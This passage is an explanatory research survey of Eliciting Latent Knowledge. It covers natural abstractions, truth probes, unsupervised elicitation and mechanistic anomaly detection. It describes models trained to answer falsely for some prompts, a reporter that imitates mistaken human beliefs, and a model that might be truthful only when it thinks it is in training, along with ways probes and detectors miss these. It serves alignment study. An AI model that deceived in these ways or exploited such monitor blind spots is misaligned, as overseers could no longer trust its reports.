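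The oracle would still have to locate that knowledge. Suppose one pattern in the trace tracks whether the dog's organs work, another tracks whether the dog can survive in its surroundings, and a third predicts what people would call healthy if they understood the situation. All three might match every easy label, and then the labels could not distinguish between them, as in the vault with two neurons. The third pattern is also easy to confuse with a prediction of what people would say while they were still mistaken, and choosing that prediction would produce the human simulator again.

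### If concepts follow the structure of the world

Values would matter less if the world itself left only a few concepts to choose from. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who discussed the 2022 post with its authors, had proposed something close to this. Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
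- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- A wide variety of minds learn approximately the same summaries.

A gas is the standard example. Its molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows until little besides a few quantities, such as total energy and volume, is useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use these quantities. In *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* (2022), Wentworth described ELK as one of the main intended uses of natural abstraction. One could search the predictor for natural abstractions and expect to find concepts that people recognize.

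A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gave an example similar to the paraglider. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, but after the airplane was invented, the law changed so that they could no longer forbid flights. The commenter took this as evidence that people redefine concepts to serve what they value. Wentworth replied that only the definition had changed, and that legal definitions are imperfect substitutes for the concepts behind them. Values influence which concepts someone uses, since an alien that cares about nothing on Earth's surface does not need the concept of a tree. But values do not determine which concepts are available, and Wentworth expected no other natural concept to be arbitrarily close to "tree".

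The reply also applies to the paragliding license, which is an imperfect substitute for skill. But "skilled pilot" and "pilot whom the law allows to fly here" are both reasonable concepts, and someone still has to choose between them. With a short list of concepts, less information is needed to choose. If eight natural concepts fit all the easy labels, three bits would be enough to single out one, but those bits can't come from the easy labels.

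Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave a more exact version. They considered two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent, a variable that neither observes directly, to explain how the two parts are related. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
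- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the details of one region give no information about the details of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If each of the two parts, X₁ and X₂, reveals Alice's latent on its own, then the parts share that information. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure only if she can compute her latent from each one alone.

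Values play no part in this proof, which counts against any claim that translating a concept always requires them. But natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem shows only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell noted, the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The approximate version also limits uncertainty only on average, but a conservative reporter has to be right even in very rare situations. If the latent has two values, a situation with a one-in-a-million chance adds at most a millionth of a bit to the average, even if the translation is useless there.

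Redundancy does suggest a way for a reporter to stop without consulting human values. In the easy cases of the vault with two neurons, either weight or glitter is enough to tell whether the diamond is present. When the two signs disagree, the redundancy condition fails. Wentworth remarked in the 2021 discussion that researchers should be able to detect such violations once they understand abstraction well. A reporter could refuse to answer whenever the signs disagree. In this vault, that rule would be conservative but not helpful, because no complicated plan produces both signs. It might be helpful in other vaults, but a heavy, glittering replica would pass the test.

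Wentworth's yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), describes natural latents as a starting point with much work left to do. How a trained network comes to represent the structure of its environment is still a wide-open question. A commenter on the update objected that concepts such as love and humor may depend on having a human kind of mind. If so, the hypothesis may help more with questions about the diamond than with questions about whether people are living well.

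### What an impossibility proof would leave possible

David Wolpert proved limits on what an inference device can infer about a universe that contains it. Flint, Shimi and Miles also considered these limits, but thought they would rule out automated identification only for self-referential questions.

Even a general proof would rule out only a mechanical way of extending a human word from labeled cases that people understand to cases they do not. Statistical learning would still be possible, and people could still build general AI that understands the world, pursues goals and talks with them. Researchers could still study a trained model piece by piece, find human concepts in it and learn what it has learned.

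Whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer, would also remain possible. The copy could study a model as patiently as the original person could, and then report whether the diamond was still in the vault. If new physics had changed what "diamond" could mean, the copy would have to adapt the concept according to its own values. Even then, the original person could trust the answer, because the two share those values.

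## What have later theory and experiments shown about generalizing and stopping?

An automated ontology identifier would have to generalize from easy cases to harder ones and stop before reaching cases where nobody should trust its answers. Researchers have since tested both abilities on language models, but their experiments cannot directly confirm or refute the argument, because they measure average accuracy on chosen tests, while the 2022 definition allows no wrong YES at all. Even if a reporter gave no wrong YES in 1,000 random test cases, its true error rate on similar cases could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. And when one method fails, another might still succeed. Experimenters also need the right answers to score a method, so their "hard" questions are ones that somebody can already answer.

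### From easy questions to hard ones

Most of these experiments replace the predictor with a language model and the reporter with a probe. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that takes the activations at one layer and scores a statement as true or false. Researchers train the probe on easy questions and test it on harder ones. They usually measure the result by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe has the order backwards.

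Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built an early test of this kind. They trained eight models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models learned to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn either what is true or what the model is about to answer, because the two agree there. Truth and answer differ on Bob's questions, much as the direct translator and the human simulator differ when a plan can fool people.

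The probes on the middle layers mostly learned the truth. Mallen and colleagues trained them on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's mistakes averaged 0.53 and one trained on correct answers averaged 0.87. The best type of probe closed 75% of that gap, scoring a little under 0.8. This is good evidence that a model's activations can encode the truth while the model gives a false answer, but a probe that ranks about one pair in five wrongly is far from conservative.

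Later studies found sharper limits on generalization. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country. It scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. So the activations contained a simple rule that worked fairly well, but the probe trained on the easier statements did not learn it. This may be because the model can judge a two-city statement by checking each city, without counting. The length of the five-city statements may also have lowered the probe's score.

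Success on the easy questions did not reveal such failures. In some early layers, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements but got negated ones almost entirely backwards. Probes on larger models have similar problems. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of truth also transferred well to one another, but a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on those five types.

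An experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) closely resembles the vault with two neurons. Probes trained only on cases where the truth matched the answer expected of the model scored 0.006 on cases where the two differed. Probes also trained on labeled cases of disagreement scored 1.000, but an owner who cannot label such cases cannot use this remedy.

Sometimes another feature is more conspicuous than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school math problem. They then added a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy, whereas adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5. The researchers also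 asked for the factual correctness of a set of political statements, but nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

In the same study, a probe trained only on statements that one number is larger than another scored 0.87 at separating safe computer commands from malicious ones in Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.67 in the 8B model. Probes trained on easy labels can evidently generalize to very different tasks, but nobody can yet predict when they will.

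### Models that learn from their own labels

The iteration scheme turns a reporter's answers into training labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did something similar without any correct labels at the start. Their algorithm gives random labels to a few examples, such as eight, and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
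2. Repair contradictions, such as two different answers to one math problem that are both marked correct.
3. Keep the change if the labels now predict one another better. Otherwise, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

They then trained the model further on its own labels. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on external labels.

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on outside labels |
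|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to math problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) |
| Guessing the gender of a blog's author | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on the misconceptions task fell only moderately. They attributed this to the algorithm's ability to revisit and correct labels. The 2022 iteration has no such step, because a YES that enters the easy set stays there. The experiment therefore suggests that adding one would improve the scheme, but it provides little evidence about a long chain of ever harder cases, since all the examples for a task came from one pool of similar questions. The final models also made many mistakes, and 23% of their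 verdicts on math solutions were wrong.

Two of the tasks bear on where an identifier could get information about human values. People's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness depend partly on values, and the model's own labels were more useful than those of individual annotators. This supports the suggestion that a predictor can learn about common human values from human writing. Wen and colleagues also invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model did no better than guessing when neither its general training nor the task description had revealed this preference. Neither task required the model to extend a concept to a situation that people do not yet understand.

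In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods. In one, the model labels the data repeatedly, each time with its answers from the previous round in the prompt as examples. Canavan and colleagues reported that this method's labels were about as accurate as those from Wen's algorithm and took much less computation. But it too lost accuracy when the prompt contained the remark about a character's opinion. Labels can agree because the same misleading cue affected all of them.

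According to a theorem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), self-training succeeds when the model's initial expectations are already a good approximation to the process that generates the data. This shows that self-training can work, but the condition is demanding. The theorem assumes that earlier training has already brought the model's expectations close to that process, much as the 2022 definition assumes a predictor that does useful computation.

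### Detecting a different mechanism

Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022 as another way to use a model's internal computation. A detector flags a case when the predictor reaches its answer by a different mechanism than in trusted cases. In the SmartVault's trusted cases, the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because a diamond is there. If a plan puts a screen in front of the camera, the predictor may forecast the same footage because of the screen. The detector could flag this plan without translating the computation into human concepts or identifying which part represents the diamond or the screen.

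A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, the 2022 post by Flint, Shimi and Miles, had already suggested a simpler version. If every pilot in the easy set has both a license and experience or neither, a system could decline to judge a pilot who has only one. But the commenter pointed out that if the inexperienced pilots all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly, the system would need some reason to pay attention to licenses and experience instead of names.

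Names caused this trouble in early experiments. Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. However, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names for each character and used different names in training and testing. Detection became much harder for many sets of questions and easier for only one.

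Johnston and colleagues recorded the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on easy questions that each model answered honestly, then measured how unusual the activations were on hard questions. One measure was the distance from the average activation on the easy, trusted cases, adjusted for how much those activations vary in each direction. The best detector trained only on trusted cases had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. A detector that also used the unlabeled test cases reached 0.94 and 0.79.

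The scores behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On most of the arithmetic tasks, the best detectors were perfect or nearly so. When Llama judged whether a text was positive or negative, the best detector scored 0.74 and the average one 0.53, barely better than guessing. On three other sets of questions, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for the two characters, so there was little for a detector to find. No detector worked on every model and task. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might suit low-stakes uses but would need to improve before anyone relied on it for high-stakes ones.

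A reporter that uses such a detector also needs a threshold above which it refuses to answer. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.95. A threshold that lets through only 1% of the anomalous cases would also reject half of the normal ones. To let through only one anomalous case in a million, the reporter would have to reject more than 99% of the normal cases. With an AUROC of 0.76, even the 1% threshold would reject about 91% of the normal cases. The 2022 definition permits these refusals as long as the reporter still gives one correct YES outside the easy set. However, no threshold on these curves would eliminate wrong YES answers.

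### Stopping without knowledge of values

An anomaly detector needs trusted cases, a record of the predictor's computation and a measure of difference. None of these refers to what people want, so anomaly detection looks like a way to stop without knowing human values. The plan to turn a pet dog into its mirror image is a useful test of this idea.

If the predictor models the dog's molecules, or how the plan rearranges them, its computation should be very different from the one in trusted cases of surgery, and the detector could flag the plan. But a predictor trained to forecast video of the next few hours may model only organs and movement. The mirrored dog's heart and lungs would keep working for the usual reasons, so the detector, which can detect only differences that the predictor computes, might find nothing unusual.

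A detector that flagged the mirrored dog would probably flag the mirrored diamond too. In the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint, Shimi and Miles agreed that refusing in both cases would be reasonable, but doubted that a reporter would learn to do so by itself. They wanted a way to detect cases that are "out of distribution with respect to our values", meaning unlike the training cases in ways that people care about. They also pointed out that a system that refuses every very sophisticated plan would lose out to less cautious systems.

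Anomaly detection could therefore give a cautious rule for stopping that doesn't need information about values, as long as the predictor computes the relevant difference and the owner can tolerate losing some good plans.

A reporter should also stop at questions that have no settled answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B by mixing solutions to math problems with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the political claims scores in between. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the math. At 50%, a method is about equally confident on both kinds of statement, and at higher percentages it is more confident about the math. All the methods without correct labels for these statements stayed below 60%, so they were at most slightly more confident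 about the math, even though some of them separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

### How hard the problem looks now

In 2021, Christiano estimated that ELK had perhaps a 50% chance of having a worst-case solution. Neither the self-improvement theorem nor Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem settles whether one exists. The impossibility theorem does not cover methods that read a model's internal computation.

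ARC now aims to produce formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, which it regards as the most promising approach to the research agenda in its ELK report. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) writes that if researchers understood why a model's predictions are accurate in training, they could forecast when that accuracy would fail in new conditions. For example, the explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such an explanation would address both generalizing and stopping, since it would show where the model's answers remain reliable and where they do not.

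The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he considers less likely than not. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple math problems by running it many times, but they cannot yet calculate the rate by analyzing the network.

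On its list of posts, the Alignment Research Center says it made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than one of its researchers had seen since first joining as an intern in 2022. Much of its recent work aims to estimate a network's average output by analyzing the network, as accurately as running it on many random inputs would. The center has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for small networks with random weights. These networks are much simpler than a trained language model, whose weights encode a great deal about the world.

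Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The 2021 estimate of 50% was about whether a solution exists at all, so the lower figure doesn't mean that estimate has fallen. Christiano also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
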